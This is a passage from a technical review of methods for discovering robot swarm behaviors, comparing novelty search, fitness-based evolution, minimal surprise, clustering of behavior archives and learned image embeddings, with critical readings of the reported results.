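Gomes and colleagues tried 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 for w, the weight on novelty, and chose 0.75. With that weight, the fittest controller in the population, with a fitness of 1 and a novelty of 0.2, would score 0.40. An unusual controller that performs poorly, with a fitness of 0.1 and a novelty of 0.9, would score 0.70. Fitness can still decide between two controllers that are about equally unusual.

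Both remedies beat pure novelty search with the four-number descriptor, but all three performed about equally well with the two-number descriptor. Both remedies reached the same broad range of behaviors as pure novelty search but tested more controllers in the regions where robots survived.

When the goal is to map behaviors, swarms that fail in many different ways are part of the result, so neither remedy is obviously an improvement. Uneven search effort is still a problem, though. If speed is easy to vary and survival is hard to achieve, the map will be dense along the speed axis and nearly empty where several robots survive, whether or not survival is a goal.

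### When the task score is a good guide

Gomes and colleagues found little deception in the aggregation task, where seven robots had to gather. They used networks, random baselines and numbers of runs like those in the charging experiment. After 250 generations, the best scores from fitness-based evolution and from novelty search with the joint descriptor (distance from the center and number of clusters) did not differ significantly. Novelty search did significantly worse when the descriptor was only the number of clusters.

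The two methods searched very differently, however. From about generation 5 to generation 40, novelty search was ahead with every descriptor. Gomes and colleagues used a self-organizing map to sort the behaviors found by fitness-based evolution and by the novelty search that used distance from the center. About 40% of the controllers from fitness-based evolution fell into two regions of the map where the robots did not gather at all, compared with 10% from novelty search. Robots that stand still get acceptable scores at first because they do not drift apart.

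In two other regions, the robots first moved farther apart and gathered later. Novelty search placed 5.4% of its controllers there, compared with 0.3% for fitness-based evolution. The solutions that use the walls begin this way, because robots heading for different walls spread out and lose fitness before they meet. Fitness-based evolution found an equally good way to gather but largely missed this class of alternatives, and for mapping possible behaviors that omission matters more than the tie in the best scores.

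The difference in network size was small. Among controllers scoring above 0.85, the simplest averaged 81.7 neurons and connections after novelty search and 83.2 after fitness-based evolution. The starting size was 71. The gap was larger in the charging task, where fitness-based evolution had more trouble.

Fitness-based search did better than novelty search in a later experiment, reported in *Novelty and Objective-based Neuroevolution of a Physical Robot Swarm* (Stonedahl, Stonedahl and colleagues, 2017). Eight robots built from LEGO Mindstorms kits looked for eight targets in a U-shaped arena. Each robot repeatedly measured the distance to obstacles in 12 directions, chose an angle, turned and drove 40 cm. A robot that found a target stayed there. The score was the fraction of targets found in eight minutes.

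They evolved the controllers in simulation with NEAT, running each method 30 times for 120 generations. For novelty search, the descriptor recorded every robot's position every ten seconds, as a mean and a standard deviation over ten trials. It contained roughly 1,500 numbers and did not include whether a robot had found a target.

The two methods performed equally well at generation 35, but fitness-based search was significantly better in the last generation. Novelty search's scores declined slightly toward the end, and Stonedahl and colleagues think this is because it had already recorded the successful behaviors and moved on to worse ones. The best controller from novelty search appeared in generation 76 of one run, so a researcher who kept only the final population would have lost it.

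The team then tested the best controller from each method on the physical robots, with 32 trials per controller and one fixed arrangement of targets. The controller from fitness-based search again did slightly better. In 1,000 simulated trials with varying targets, both evolved controllers beat a simple rule that the students had written by hand, but both had probably adapted to the shape of this arena. On the real robots, the novelty search controller's advantage over the handwritten rule was too small to be statistically reliable.

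The pattern in network size was also reversed. The best fitness-based controller had one connection, so each robot chose its turn from one of its 12 distance readings. The best controller from novelty search had three. Novelty search later evolved larger networks, some with 15 to 19 connections, which moved the swarm around the arena in visibly different ways but did not find more targets. Stonedahl and colleagues conclude that the task was easier than they had expected and mostly free of deception.

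They also cite the 2013 aggregation results as a case where fitness-based evolution outperformed novelty search. That was true when novelty search used only the number of clusters, but with the joint descriptor it performed as well as fitness-based evolution.

The experiments are consistent with each other if novelty search has the advantage only under two conditions. The task score must mislead the search or give it no direction, and new values of the descriptor must also lead toward a solution. The charging task met both conditions with the two-number descriptor but only the first with the four-number one. In the target search, the score was a good guide from the start, so time spent on unusual movements brought no benefit. Three tasks with five to eight robots are little evidence for a rule. The rule is also hard to apply in advance. Stonedahl and colleagues, for example, had no reason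 beforehand to think their task would be easy.

These comparisons all judge a method by how well its best controller performs a task. Mattson and colleagues instead use novelty search to find the set of behaviors that a mixed swarm can produce. The relevant baseline is then random sampling, because a fitness-based search has no objective to optimize.

### Searching without a task

A search that ignores the task can still find useful behaviors. In 2018 the Lisbon group behind the 2013 experiments evolved repertoires of swarm controllers using a quality-diversity search whose descriptor and quality score were not tied to any task. The researchers then tested the repertoires on eight swarm tasks. For most tasks, the repertoires contained behaviors that performed almost as well as controllers evolved specifically for the task. The result supports general-purpose repertoires, but it provides little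 evidence about whether they cover all possible behaviors, since the eight tasks test only for behaviors that someone had already thought of.

In *Evolving Behavior Allocations in Robot Swarms*, Hallauer, Nitschke and Hart (2024) similarly separated the two stages for swarms whose robots behave differently from one another. They first evolved a large repertoire of diverse behaviors, then used a second evolutionary search to allocate them among the robots. These swarms did significantly better at their tasks than swarms evolved directly.

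Minimal surprise is a route to variety that needs neither a task nor a distance between behaviors. In Kaiser and Hamann (2024), in *Innate Motivation for Robot Swarms by Minimizing Surprise*, every robot has two neural networks that evolve together. One chooses the robot's next action, and the other predicts what its sensors will read at the next step. Fitness is the average accuracy of the predictions:

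F = (1/TNR) Σ (1 − |p − s|)

The sum covers all T time steps, N robots and R sensors, where p is the predicted reading and s is the actual one. If a robot has 14 sensors that read 0 or 1 and it predicts 13 correctly, its accuracy at that step is 13/14, or 0.93.

Fitness depends only on the predictions, so evolution favors movements that make the surroundings easier to predict. For example, two robots that face each other on neighboring squares block each other's way, so each can correctly predict a robot in front of it at every step for as long as they stay in that position.

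A standard objection to such methods is the dark-room problem, which is that the easiest way to avoid surprise is to sit in a dark, unchanging room. Kaiser and Hamann answer that a swarm robot's surroundings include other moving robots, so it can predict its sensor readings well only if its neighbors also settle into regular behavior.

They tested the method with 100 simulated robots on a grid whose opposite edges join. Each run tested 50 pairs of networks per generation for 100 generations, and they kept the best pair from each of 50 runs. In 2020 they compared the results with novelty search, using the average of each of the 14 sensor readings at the last step as the descriptor. They counted all 250,000 controllers from 50 novelty search runs.

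| Pattern at the last step | Minimal surprise, 15 × 15 grid | Novelty search, 15 × 15 grid | Minimal surprise, 20 × 20 grid | Novelty search, 20 × 20 grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups and clusters | 72% | 72% | 6% | 51% |
| Lines | 20% | 10% | 25% | 9% |
| Pairs | 2% | 8% | 27% | 4% |
| Regular lattices | 6% | 1% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Random dispersion | 0% | 9% | 42% | 36% |

Kaiser and Hamann call minimal surprise competitive with novelty search in diversity. By their measure, the two methods spread their results over eight patterns almost equally evenly on the smaller grid, and novelty search did so somewhat more evenly on the larger one. However, novelty search had 5,000 times as many controllers in which a pattern could turn up by chance. A controller counted as forming a pattern even if only a few of its robots took part.

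Minimal surprise produced more complete patterns than novelty search with the same sensor descriptor, with a larger share of the robots taking part. The 2024 comparison also included a separate analysis of the 50 most complete of the 250,000 novelty search results. These were more complete than the results of minimal surprise, but most were groups of some kind, and patterns that need exact positioning were rare. This trade-off is important for a designer who wants a few usable controllers. Even the 0.2% of lattices is valuable for a map, because it amounts to several hundred recorded cases of a pattern that minimal surprise never produced on the larger grid.

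A further test in 2024 suggests that evolution contributed less to the variety than the reward did. Kaiser and Hamann generated 5,000 random pairs of networks, kept the pair with the most accurate predictions, and repeated this 50 times for each grid size. The resulting mix of patterns differed significantly from the evolved mix on only 2 of 20 grid sizes. However, the test could easily miss modest differences with 50 results per size. Across all sizes, evolution produced more lines, pairs and squares, and it also produced more complete patterns on the 12 largest grids.

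Minimal surprise does not directly select for variety. Each run improves one kind of behavior, and variety comes from starting runs with different random networks. Kaiser and Hamann acknowledge that if a trivial behavior is easy to predict in a given environment, most runs will end with it. On the largest grids, almost every run ended in pairs or random dispersion. A 16 × 16 grid produced the most varied results, with seven of nine patterns. Researchers who want variety therefore have to find a suitable density, which replaces some of the work of choosing a descriptor. According to the project's website, *Minimize Surprise*, later work combines the method with MAP-Elites to increase diversity.

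The reward also favors what Kaiser and Hamann call "boring" behaviors. A swarm that repeatedly forms a cluster and breaks it up at irregular intervals would be hard for its own robots to predict, so this search would tend to discard it, even though an operator might particularly want to know about it. Novelty search has no bias against irregular behavior as such, but it can distinguish that swarm only if the descriptor records change over time. The sensor averages in these experiments did not, because they came only from the last step.

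## Mapping the behaviors of robots with one binary sensor

The robot with four wheel speeds and one forward-facing sensor is simple enough that a reader can follow the mapping process from a single controller to a finished list of behaviors. Researchers first studied it for one task, gathering scattered robots into a cluster.

### How four speeds gather a group

In *Self-Organized Aggregation without Computation*, Gauci, Chen and colleagues (2014) used a grid to cover the whole controller space of the e-puck, a two-wheeled research robot 7.4 cm across. Each controller had four wheel speeds, and each speed could take 21 values from −1 to 1, which gives 21⁴ = 194,481 controllers. They simulated each controller 100 times with ten robots at random starting positions and scored how spread out the robots were, giving more weight to later moments.

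The best controller was [−0.7, −1, 1, −1]. When no robot is ahead, both wheels turn backward, the right one faster, so the robot reverses clockwise around a circle. The radius of the circle is:

R = (w/2) × (right speed + left speed) / (right speed − left speed)

Here w is the distance between the wheels, 5.1 cm, so R = 2.55 × (−1.7)/(−0.3) = 14.45 cm. When another robot comes into view, the wheels turn at full speed in opposite directions, so the robot spins on the spot.

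The spin is what brings the robots together. The center of the robot's circle lies off to its left, so it swings around as the robot spins. By the time the other robot drops out of view, the center has moved closer to it. For one moving robot and one stationary robot of radius r, Gauci and colleagues derived the size of this shift. If the center was at distance d from the stationary robot before the spin, the distance afterwards is:

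d′ = √(d² − 4Rr)

For two e-pucks, r is 3.7 cm and 4Rr is about 214 cm². A starting distance of 50 cm shrinks to 47.8 cm after one spin and 45.5 cm after two. The robots meet within ten loops, which takes less than a minute and a half.

Controllers that drive straight at any robot they see, which an engineer might have tried first, did worse in the grid search. Driving straight when no robot is in view also did badly. Gauci, Chen and colleagues explain in the supplement to *Evolving Aggregation Behaviors in Multi-Robot Systems* (2012) that a robot at the edge of the group that happens to face outward would then leave for good.

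The 2014 controller worked well with larger groups. All 100 simulations with 100 robots ended in a single cluster, as did every simulation with up to 1,000. In 30 trials with 40 physical e-pucks, an average of 98.6% of the robots were in the largest cluster after 15 minutes. Gauci and colleagues proved that no controller can guarantee aggregation if the sensor's range is limited. In simulation, however, the range could fall to about 30% of the widest starting distance between robots with almost no loss of performance.

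They also published a proof that two robots with unlimited range always meet. Steinberg and Solovey (2025), in *Impossibility of Self-Organized Aggregation without Computation*, showed that the proof does not cover a case in which two robots reverse around the same circle at the same speed and never see each other. In their simulations of two robots from 10,000 random starts, the controller failed in 4.24% of runs.

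Larger groups can get stuck too. In *Deadlock and Noise in Self-Organized Aggregation Without Computation* (2021), Daymude, Harasha and colleagues placed robots in back-to-back pairs where no robot sees another. Each robot therefore tries to reverse, but its partner blocks it. Steinberg and Solovey then proved that no choice of four speeds gathers every number of robots from every starting position.

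These proofs assume perfect motion without wheel slip. According to Daymude and colleagues, collisions and slipping free real e-pucks from deadlock. But when Steinberg and Solovey simulated a related controller with one robot enclosed in a ring of others, some runs still failed after they added noise and slip. An "aggregation" label on a map therefore means that the controller usually makes the robots aggregate.

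### Rules for circling and spreading out

Other speeds produce a rotating ring. *Analytical Swarm Chemistry* (Vega, Mattson and colleagues, 2025) studies a rule under which each robot drives forward at speed v, turning left at rate ω when it detects another robot and right at the same rate otherwise.

A lone robot under this rule drives in a clockwise circle of radius v/ω. In a ring that moves clockwise, the next robot is slightly to the right of the direction of travel. A robot that cannot see its neighbor turns right until it can, then turns left until it loses sight of it again. The neighbor stays at the edge of its view, and its path wobbles around a circle wider than the one it would drive alone. If the robot sees its neighbor for a fraction f of the time, its average turning rate to the right is ω(1 − 2f), so the radius of the ring is roughly:

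ring radius = v / (ω(1 − 2f))

With f = 3/8, the ring is four times as wide as the lone robot's circle.

The ring forms only with certain combinations of robot count, speed, turning rate and field of view. *Agent-Based Emulation for Deploying Robot Swarm Behaviors* (2024) describes these conditions as not yet fully characterized. Vega and colleagues look for them by simulating each combination several times and plotting how often the ring appears. They seek conditions that are sufficient for the ring and accept that it may also form under others.

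They also study a rule that spreads robots out. A robot spins in place while it sees no other robot and reverses in a straight line when it sees one. Under suitable conditions, the robots back away from one another until they are spaced about evenly.

Rings had already appeared in a search for aggregation. In the 2012 experiments by Gauci and colleagues, one evolutionary run, using a controller with memory, ended with robots that formed a circle. The run was a failure because the goal was aggregation, but the circle would have been a discovery in a search for possible behaviors.

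### From 8,020 controllers to six behaviors

Brown and colleagues ran such a search in 2018 with 30 simulated robots. They used novelty search with their five features as the descriptor, compared each behavior with its 15 nearest neighbors, and archived every controller. The search ran for 100 generations of 100 controllers each. The evolutionary method, NEAT, carries the most novel controllers into the next generation unchanged, so the archive held 8,020 entries instead of 10,000.

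A person cannot watch all 8,020 simulations, so Brown and colleagues reduced the archive in two steps. They first used t-SNE, which turns each list of five numbers into a position on a flat map. It estimates how likely each pair of points is to be neighbors in the original space, then moves the points on the map until the neighbors match as closely as possible. Similar behaviors end up side by side, but the axes have no units and the distance between separate groups means little. Brown and colleagues intended this step to make the data easier to see and to stop the clustering from splitting one behavior into several groups, which tended to happen in five dimensions.

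They then divided the flat map into k clusters with k-medoids, which picks one actual data point, the medoid, as the center of each cluster. Every medoid therefore comes with a controller that the researchers can run again. They named the behavior of each medoid after watching it.

| Behavior | What the robots do |
|---|---|
| Cyclic pursuit | Revolve in a perfect, evenly spaced circle |
| Aggregation | Spiral into a single cluster |
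| Wall following | Spread out to the boundary and slide along it |
| Dispersal | Spiral away from one another |
| Milling | Chase one another around without forming a perfect circle |
| Random | Drive in separate circles with no group pattern |

Cyclic pursuit and aggregation were already known for this robot. Brown and colleagues believed that wall following, dispersal and milling were new. They did not count the "random" class as emergent, and its name is slightly misleading because each robot's path may be regular.

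Brown and colleagues list wall following separately from cyclic pursuit because its movements and features differ. However, it could be seen as a circle too big for the arena, and a larger arena could remove it from the list without any change to the robots.

### How clustering changes the list

Nobody knows in advance how many behaviors there are, so Brown and colleagues tried every k from 2 to 10. They also tried hierarchical clustering, which starts with each point as its own cluster and repeatedly joins the two clusters with the closest pair of members until k clusters remain. The table below shows how many different kinds of behavior appeared among the cluster centers, counting clockwise and counterclockwise versions separately.

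| Number of clusters | Kinds found by k-medoids | Kinds found by hierarchical clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 7 | 7 | 4 |
| 8 | 7 | 4 |
| 9 | 8 | 5 |
| 10 | 8 | 4 |

Using more clusters does not always reveal more kinds of behavior. With k-medoids, five clusters produced fewer kinds than four because two kinds each appeared twice.

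K-medoids cuts the flat map into roughly equal parts, even where this splits a visible group of points, while hierarchical clustering picks out small, isolated groups. Many of these groups were cyclic pursuit at different speeds and radii, and hierarchical clustering never returned milling. Brown and colleagues do not call either method better, since k-medoids gives more distinct behaviors and hierarchical clustering shows more variation within a single behavior.

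Either clustering method can miss a rare behavior. If 20 of the 8,020 controllers produced an unusual pattern, dividing the archive into ten clusters of about 800 controllers each would probably put those 20 in a cluster whose medoid showed something else. Hierarchical clustering would find them only if they lay far from everything else on the flat map. The six behaviors were common or isolated enough to supply a cluster center, and the archive may contain others that nobody watched.

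The 2018 study did not compare novelty search with any other way of filling the archive. An almost exhaustive comparison is feasible for this robot. Gauci and colleagues had already simulated a grid of about 24 times as many controllers as the archive held, each 100 times, but they scored only aggregation. Recording a behavior descriptor for every run on that grid would show what novelty search had missed, at least to a resolution of 0.1 in wheel speed.

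### Two types of robot

The 2023 study by Mattson and colleagues considered 1.89 × 10¹¹ possible 24-robot swarms, too many to search with a grid. Each automated search tested 5,000 of them, in 50 generations of 100. A clustering method then sorted the results into 20 clusters, and the researchers watched and named the swarm at the center of each.

Across all their experiments, they found 23 behaviors. Five were the ones from 2018, and they report the other 18 as new for computation-free robots. In "snake", a line of robots of one type chases one or more robots of the other type. In "containment", one type tries to spread out while the other fences it in. In "site traversal", one type stays almost still and the other darts from one stationary robot to the next.

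Mattson and colleagues note that most of the behaviors can be described as two one-type behaviors happening together. For example, their list includes "aggregation + dispersal", in which half the robots gather in the middle and the rest move away from them. Five one-type behaviors allow ten different pairs, so part of the increase from 5 to 23 behaviors comes from combining known ones. Other behaviors would be hard to predict from their parts. In "flail", a few robots aggregate and keep bumping into a line of followers, which makes the line swing around them like a chain.

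Whether a behavior is possible can depend on the ratio of the two robot types. The published "snake" has one robot of one type and 23 of the other, and the researchers say an even mix could not have produced it.

The larger controller space also made a known behavior hard to find. The published controller for cyclic pursuit gives both types the same four speeds, so the swarm effectively has one type. The automated comparisons covered 12 combinations of descriptor and search method, with 180 cluster centers for each. Only two of these 2,160 centers showed cyclic pursuit. The researchers could recognize this gap because they already knew the behavior, but they could miss an equally rare unknown behavior without realizing it.

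### Novelty search against random sampling

To find out whether novelty search was worth using, Mattson and colleagues also filled archives with 5,000 randomly chosen swarms and clustered them in the same way. They repeated the comparison with three descriptors:

- the five hand-made features from 2018
- a learned embedding, which is five numbers from a neural network trained on images of one-type swarms
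- ResNet18, a generic image network trained to sort pictures into 1,000 classes, from which they took 512 numbers

Each descriptor had a version for the whole swarm and a "by type" version that also described or marked the two types separately. The table gives the average number of distinct behaviors over three runs. Spectral clustering, a third method, groups points by how they are connected to their neighbors.

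| Descriptor and clustering | Novelty, whole swarm | Novelty, by type | Random, whole swarm | Random, by type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made, k-medoids | 7.67 | 8.33 | 6.33 | 6.00 |
| Hand-made, hierarchical | 8.00 | 8.67 | 7.00 | 7.33 |
| Hand-made, spectral | 8.00 | 8.33 | 7.00 | 5.67 |
| Learned, k-medoids | 7.00 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 8.00 |
| Learned, hierarchical | 7.00 | 8.00 | 6.33 | 7.00 |
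| Learned, spectral | 6.67 | 7.67 | 7.00 | 7.33 |
| ResNet18, k-medoids | 4.67 | 4.33 | 8.67 | 7.00 |
| ResNet18, hierarchical | 4.00 | 5.00 | 7.33 | 7.67 |
| ResNet18, spectral | 5.67 | 5.00 | 7.00 | 8.33 |

With the hand-made features, the better version of novelty search found 18% to 32% more behaviors than the better version of random sampling, a gain of only one or two behaviors. With the learned embedding, novelty search found 14% more with hierarchical clustering and 5% more with spectral clustering, but fewer with k-medoids. With ResNet18, it found fewer in every comparison.

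With only three runs and some standard errors above one behavior, the smaller gaps could be due to chance. The results for ResNet18 are clearer, because the better version of random sampling beat novelty search by 2.7 to 4 behaviors. These poor results came when the network guided the search as well as sorting the swarms. Using it only to cluster random swarms yielded as many as 8.67 behaviors, which equals the best result of novelty search with any descriptor.

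One possible reason is that, with ResNet18, novelty search produced far more results labeled "random" (the study's label for any uninteresting result) than random sampling did. These results made up 72% of the cluster centers with the whole-swarm version and 61% with the by-type version, compared with 27% for random sampling. With the learned embedding, the share was about 48% under novelty search and 34% to 35% under random sampling. With the hand-made features, the share did not differ consistently between the two search methods.

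Novelty search can favor incoherent motion because a swarm can be disordered in so many ways. Two images of a rotating ring look much alike, so the second ring gets a low novelty score. But a descriptor that responds to details of the image may place two disordered swarms far apart because their robots and trails are in different places, even though both look like a mess to a person. The second disordered swarm then gets a high novelty score and becomes a parent, and its children are likely to be disordered in yet another way. The archive fills with such swarms, and clustering returns them as typical examples.

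Mattson and colleagues hypothesize a similar explanation. It also fits the better results with hand-made features, which average over all the robots and so give many disordered swarms similar values. Novelty search is then less likely to keep collecting them.

### A person instead of clusters

Mattson and colleagues then replaced the clustering step with a person. After each generation of novelty search, the program showed the person the three most novel swarms, and the person could save any that looked interesting and distinct. These choices did not affect the search, which still selected parent controllers by novelty alone.

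This version found an average of 16.66 behaviors over three trials. The researchers compared it with three alternatives:

| Method | Swarms a person saw | Advantage of the human-assisted search |
|---|---|---|
| Random samples shown to a person | 150 | 38.8% |
| Swarm Chemistry, in which a person chooses the parents | Up to 8 per generation | 28.15% |
| Best automated search with clustering | 20 | 91.4% |

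The 91.4% figure exaggerates the benefit of human judgment. Over 50 generations, the person saw 150 candidates, while clustering returned only 20. With the by-type hand-made features, about 38% of the cluster centers were "random", which left roughly 12 that could show coherent behaviors. Even if each had shown a different one, clustering could not have averaged 16.66. A search that returned 150 clusters would have been a fairer comparison, but the study did not include one.

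The comparison with random samples is more even, because a person looked at 150 swarms in both cases. Novelty search found 38.8% more behaviors, or between 16 and 17 compared with about 12 from the random samples. This is the study's best evidence that novelty search helps, since it found unusual swarms that a random sample of the same size missed. It required 5,000 simulations instead of 150, but that matters little when people's time is scarcer than computing time.

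The researchers did all the judging themselves and acknowledge that they ran no study with outside users. They wrote descriptions of the 23 behaviors to keep their labels consistent, but another group might merge "milling" with "cyclic pursuit", as Vega and colleagues do, or might not count two known patterns side by side as a new behavior. Either choice would change the totals and perhaps the percentages. By the researchers' own count, the average human-assisted search missed about six of the 23 behaviors found across all their experiments.

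## Learning to tell behaviors apart from video and human labels

Brown's five features came from people who already had a good idea of how one-sensor robots move. A robot with different sensors might need other features, which are hard to choose before seeing what the robots do. In 2023, Mattson and Brown tried to avoid this problem by training a neural network to compute the descriptor from a picture of each run. Their network later supplied the learned embedding in the mixed-swarm comparisons.

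### Pulling copies together and pushing runs apart

After each simulation, the program draws the paths of 24 identical robots over the last 160 steps as one 50 × 50 pixel grayscale image. Cyclic pursuit, for example, leaves a circle. The network converts the 2,500 pixel values into five numbers, to match the length of Brown's descriptor.

Mattson and Brown first trained the network by contrastive learning, in which a network learns from pairs of similar and different examples. Nobody has to label the pairs. The program picks two runs at random and makes an altered copy of one picture. It crops the picture to between 60% and 100% of its width and height, then turns it by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The original picture is the anchor, its altered copy is the positive, and the picture of the other run is the negative. The network should place the anchor closer to the positive than to the negative,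 and the triplet loss measures how far it falls short:

L = max(‖a − p‖ − ‖a − n‖ + m, 0)

Here a, p and n are the network's outputs for the anchor, positive and negative, and the double bars mean straight-line distance. The margin m is the gap the designer wants between the two distances.

Suppose the descriptor has only two numbers and the margin is 2. The network places a ring at (2, 1), a rotated copy of the ring at (2, 4) and a wall-following swarm at (6, 1). The copy is 3 away from the ring and the wall followers are 4 away. The copy is correctly the closer of the two, but the difference is smaller than the margin, so the loss is 3 − 4 + 2 = 1. Training adjusts the network to reduce this loss. If it moves the copy to (2, 3) and the wall followers to (7, 1), the distances become 2 and 5. The sum is 2 − 5 + 2 = −1, so the loss is 0 and this triplet no longer changes the network.

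Mattson and Brown simulated 10,000 random controllers and drew 16,384 triplets from them for each pass of training. The procedure treats any two runs as different, but they often show the same behavior. In a sample of 1,000 one-sensor controllers, 77.7% fell into the "random" class, so two runs picked at random would both belong to it about 60% of the time. In those cases, training pushes two disordered swarms apart just as it would a ring and a cluster.

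Mattson and Brown reply that another run is unlikely to resemble the anchor more than the anchor's own copy does. That is probably true, but the network may still learn to magnify differences between disordered swarms, and novelty search rewards such differences. This could partly explain why novelty search with this embedding returned more "random" mixed swarms than random sampling did.

### Labels and a filter

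Human labels can correct some of these errors. In a second stage of training, a person sorts pictures of a small share of the runs into known classes of behavior or marks them as new. The program then builds triplets by taking the anchor and positive from one class and the negative from another. Sixty pictures, ten in each of six classes, give 60 × 9 × 50 = 27,000 triplets. If the person judged ready-made triplets instead, the same 60 pictures would give only 20 triplets.

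Mattson and Brown also tried to discard dull controllers without simulating them. Their filter looks only at the wheel speeds [a, b, c, d], where a and b apply when the sensor reads 0. It tests for three faults:

- **Slow:** no speed reaches 0.4 in either direction, or the four speeds are small overall.
- **Passive:** the robot mostly spins in place, or it reverses its own movement whenever it sees another robot.
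- **Neglectful:** the speeds hardly change when another robot comes into view, with a distance below 0.3 between (a, b) and (c, d).

The program adds up the values measured in these tests, subtracts 5 for each failed test, and discards any controller that scores below 4. Mattson and Brown's published example of wall following, [1.0, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0], narrowly passes with a score of about 4.6. It drives in a wide curve when it sees nobody and straight ahead when it sees a robot. These two responses are a distance of only 0.1 apart, so the controller counts as neglectful, but its high speeds earn enough points elsewhere to keep it above the cutoff.

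According to Mattson and Brown, filtering reduced the share of "random" controllers from 77.7% to 40.1%, but this doesn't fit their other numbers. The filter discards 22.2% of the one-sensor controller space, so even if every discarded controller were random, the share would fall only to about 71%. In their appendix, the filter removed 230 of 777 random controllers and 12 others, which leaves 72% random. They do not explain the difference. If 72% is right, two controllers that passed the filter would still both be random about half the time.

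### Results with one sensor and two

To test the embedding, Mattson and Brown labeled 200 runs that were not in the network's training data and formed every possible triplet from them. A triplet counts as correct if the anchor is closer to the run with the same label than to the run with a different label. Random guessing would be correct half the time.

| Descriptor | One sensor | Two sensors |
|---|---|---|
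| Untrained network | 69.13% | 61.37% |
| Brown's five features | 84.65% | 67.52% |
| Network trained without labels | 86.51% | 72.11% |
| Network trained with labels and the filter | 88.09% | 74.33% |

The full method beat the hand-made features by 3.44 percentage points with one sensor and 6.81 with two. Most of the improvement with two sensors came from training without labels. The labels and the filter added 1.58 points with one sensor and 2.22 with two, but Mattson and Brown introduced them together, so their separate effects are unknown.

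Rare behaviors hardly affect these percentages, because a class with 40 labeled runs supplies 1,560 anchor-positive pairs and a class with four supplies 12. The percentages also can't be compared with the accuracies below 50% that Jesus and Kuckling found for hand-made features, because their classifier had to choose among six behaviors.

Mattson and Brown then ran novelty search with each descriptor for 100 generations of 100 controllers. They clustered the archive with k-medoids and counted the distinct behaviors among the medoids, averaging over the last ten generations. They looked at batches of 12 or 16 random controllers for the random baselines.

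| Method | One sensor, 12 results | Two sensors, 16 results |
|---|---|---|
| Random controllers | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Random controllers, filtered | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| Brown's features | 5.8 | 5.1 |
| Brown's features, filtered | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| Learned embedding with labels and filter | 6.0 | 6.1 |

These counts include "random" as a behavior, so the 6.0 for one sensor means five patterns plus random behavior. Mattson and Brown emphasize the increase from 5.1 to 6.1 with two sensors, but that compares a filtered search with an unfiltered one. When both searches use the filter, the gap is 0.8. With one sensor, the same correction widens the gap from 0.2 to 0.6. The average over ten generations gives little idea of how much separate searches would vary, because the archives from successive generations are nearly identical.

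### Two patterns that need a second sensor

The two-sensor robot has a forward sensor and an angled one, which points 30 to 120 degrees to the left or right. The sensors have four possible combinations of readings, so a controller needs eight wheel speeds and one angle. With speeds in steps of 0.1 and ten angles, there are 21⁸ × 10, or about 3.78 × 10¹¹, controllers. Mattson and Brown's figure is ten times too large.

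A two-sensor robot can do everything a one-sensor robot can, because its controller can ignore the angled sensor. Mattson and Brown found two further behaviors that they believed were new for computation-free swarms.

In a nested cycle, one ring of robots circles inside another. The outer robots respond only to their forward sensors, while the inner ones use both sensors and turn more tightly. Mattson and Brown thought that only robots with two sensors set at a suitable angle could produce this pattern. But a later study of mixed swarms by Mattson and colleagues lists nested cycles made by two types of one-sensor robots, so the claim can hold only for swarms of identical robots.

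In a concave path, the robots follow one another around a closed loop with dents in it. Mattson and Brown say that a robot turns inward when its forward sensor detects another robot and outward when its angled sensor also detects one. But the wheel speeds in their published controller turn the robot in the same direction in both cases.

The concave path appeared once in 160 random samples, and the learned method never returned it. Unfiltered novelty search with Brown's features returned it an average of 0.3 times per generation over the last ten generations, which could be a single controller that stayed a medoid for three of those generations. The learned method found more behaviors on average but missed the rarest known one. The embedding may not be the only cause, since neither Brown's features nor random sampling returned the concave path when Mattson and Brown applied the filter.

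### Training without labels

In 2025, Mattson and colleagues dropped the human labels from training. They simulated eight one-sensor robots, with speeds and friction based on measurements of physical robots, and made 6,000 training videos from random controllers. They used these videos to train a ResNet18, the type of image network that had done poorly on mixed swarms without further training. Its input was three grayscale frames from the second half of each run, which captured some change over time.

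The researchers replaced the triplet loss with SimCLR, a contrastive method that compares each example with a whole batch. The program takes 1,000 videos and makes two altered copies of each by cropping, rotating and sometimes mirroring them. For each copy, the network has to pick out its partner from the other 1,999. The loss is small when the partner is much more similar to the copy than the remaining 1,998 are. SimCLR gives the network far more comparisons at each step than the triplet loss does, but it still treats two videos of the same behavior as different.

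The researchers tested the new embedding on 500 labeled videos, using the same kind of triplet comparison as before and averaging over three training runs. It was 16 points more accurate than Brown's hand-made features for cyclic pursuit, 5 points more accurate for dispersal and no better for aggregation. Brown's features confused dispersal with random motion in 27% of comparisons.

They also ran three novelty searches with each descriptor and took ten medoids from each search. The table gives the average number of medoids per search that showed each behavior.

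| Behavior | Brown's features | 2023 triplet method | SimCLR embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | 4.33 | 3.66 | 2.0 |
| Cyclic pursuit | 0.66 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Dispersal | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Random | 5.0 | 4.33 | 5.0 |
| Distinct behaviors, without "random" | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

Only the searches using the SimCLR embedding found dispersal, and all three did. But one of them missed cyclic pursuit, which the triplet method found every time. The differences are small in absolute terms. Out of a possible nine discoveries (three behaviors in three searches), Brown's features led to five, the triplet method to six and SimCLR to eight.

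The advantage also depends almost entirely on dispersal. In the one-sensor experiments of 2023, dispersal was easy to find with the older descriptors: Brown's features returned it 2.0 times on average and the triplet method 2.9 times. The 2025 setup had fewer robots, lower speeds, friction and a smaller arena, any of which could have made dispersal harder to detect with the older descriptors. The result is good evidence for the SimCLR embedding on this robot, but only weakly suggests that it would do better on another.

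### CLIP and pictures of molecular swarms

A network trained only on swarm pictures may not learn the distinctions a person would make, because the pictures are too alike. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024) raise this concern in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* and use CLIP instead. CLIP was trained on a huge collection of internet pictures and their accompanying text to give a picture and a matching description similar lists of numbers. Those numbers can serve as a behavior descriptor without any training on swarms.

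Kumar and colleagues applied CLIP to several kinds of simulation, including "boids", simple moving agents that a shared neural network steers according to their neighbors. Their search favored simulations whose final images were far apart in CLIP's output, and it found flocking, snaking, grouping and circling. The results looked slightly less varied when they replaced CLIP with DINOv2, a network trained only on images, and much less varied when they used raw pixels. They compared the results by eye and did not simulate robots.

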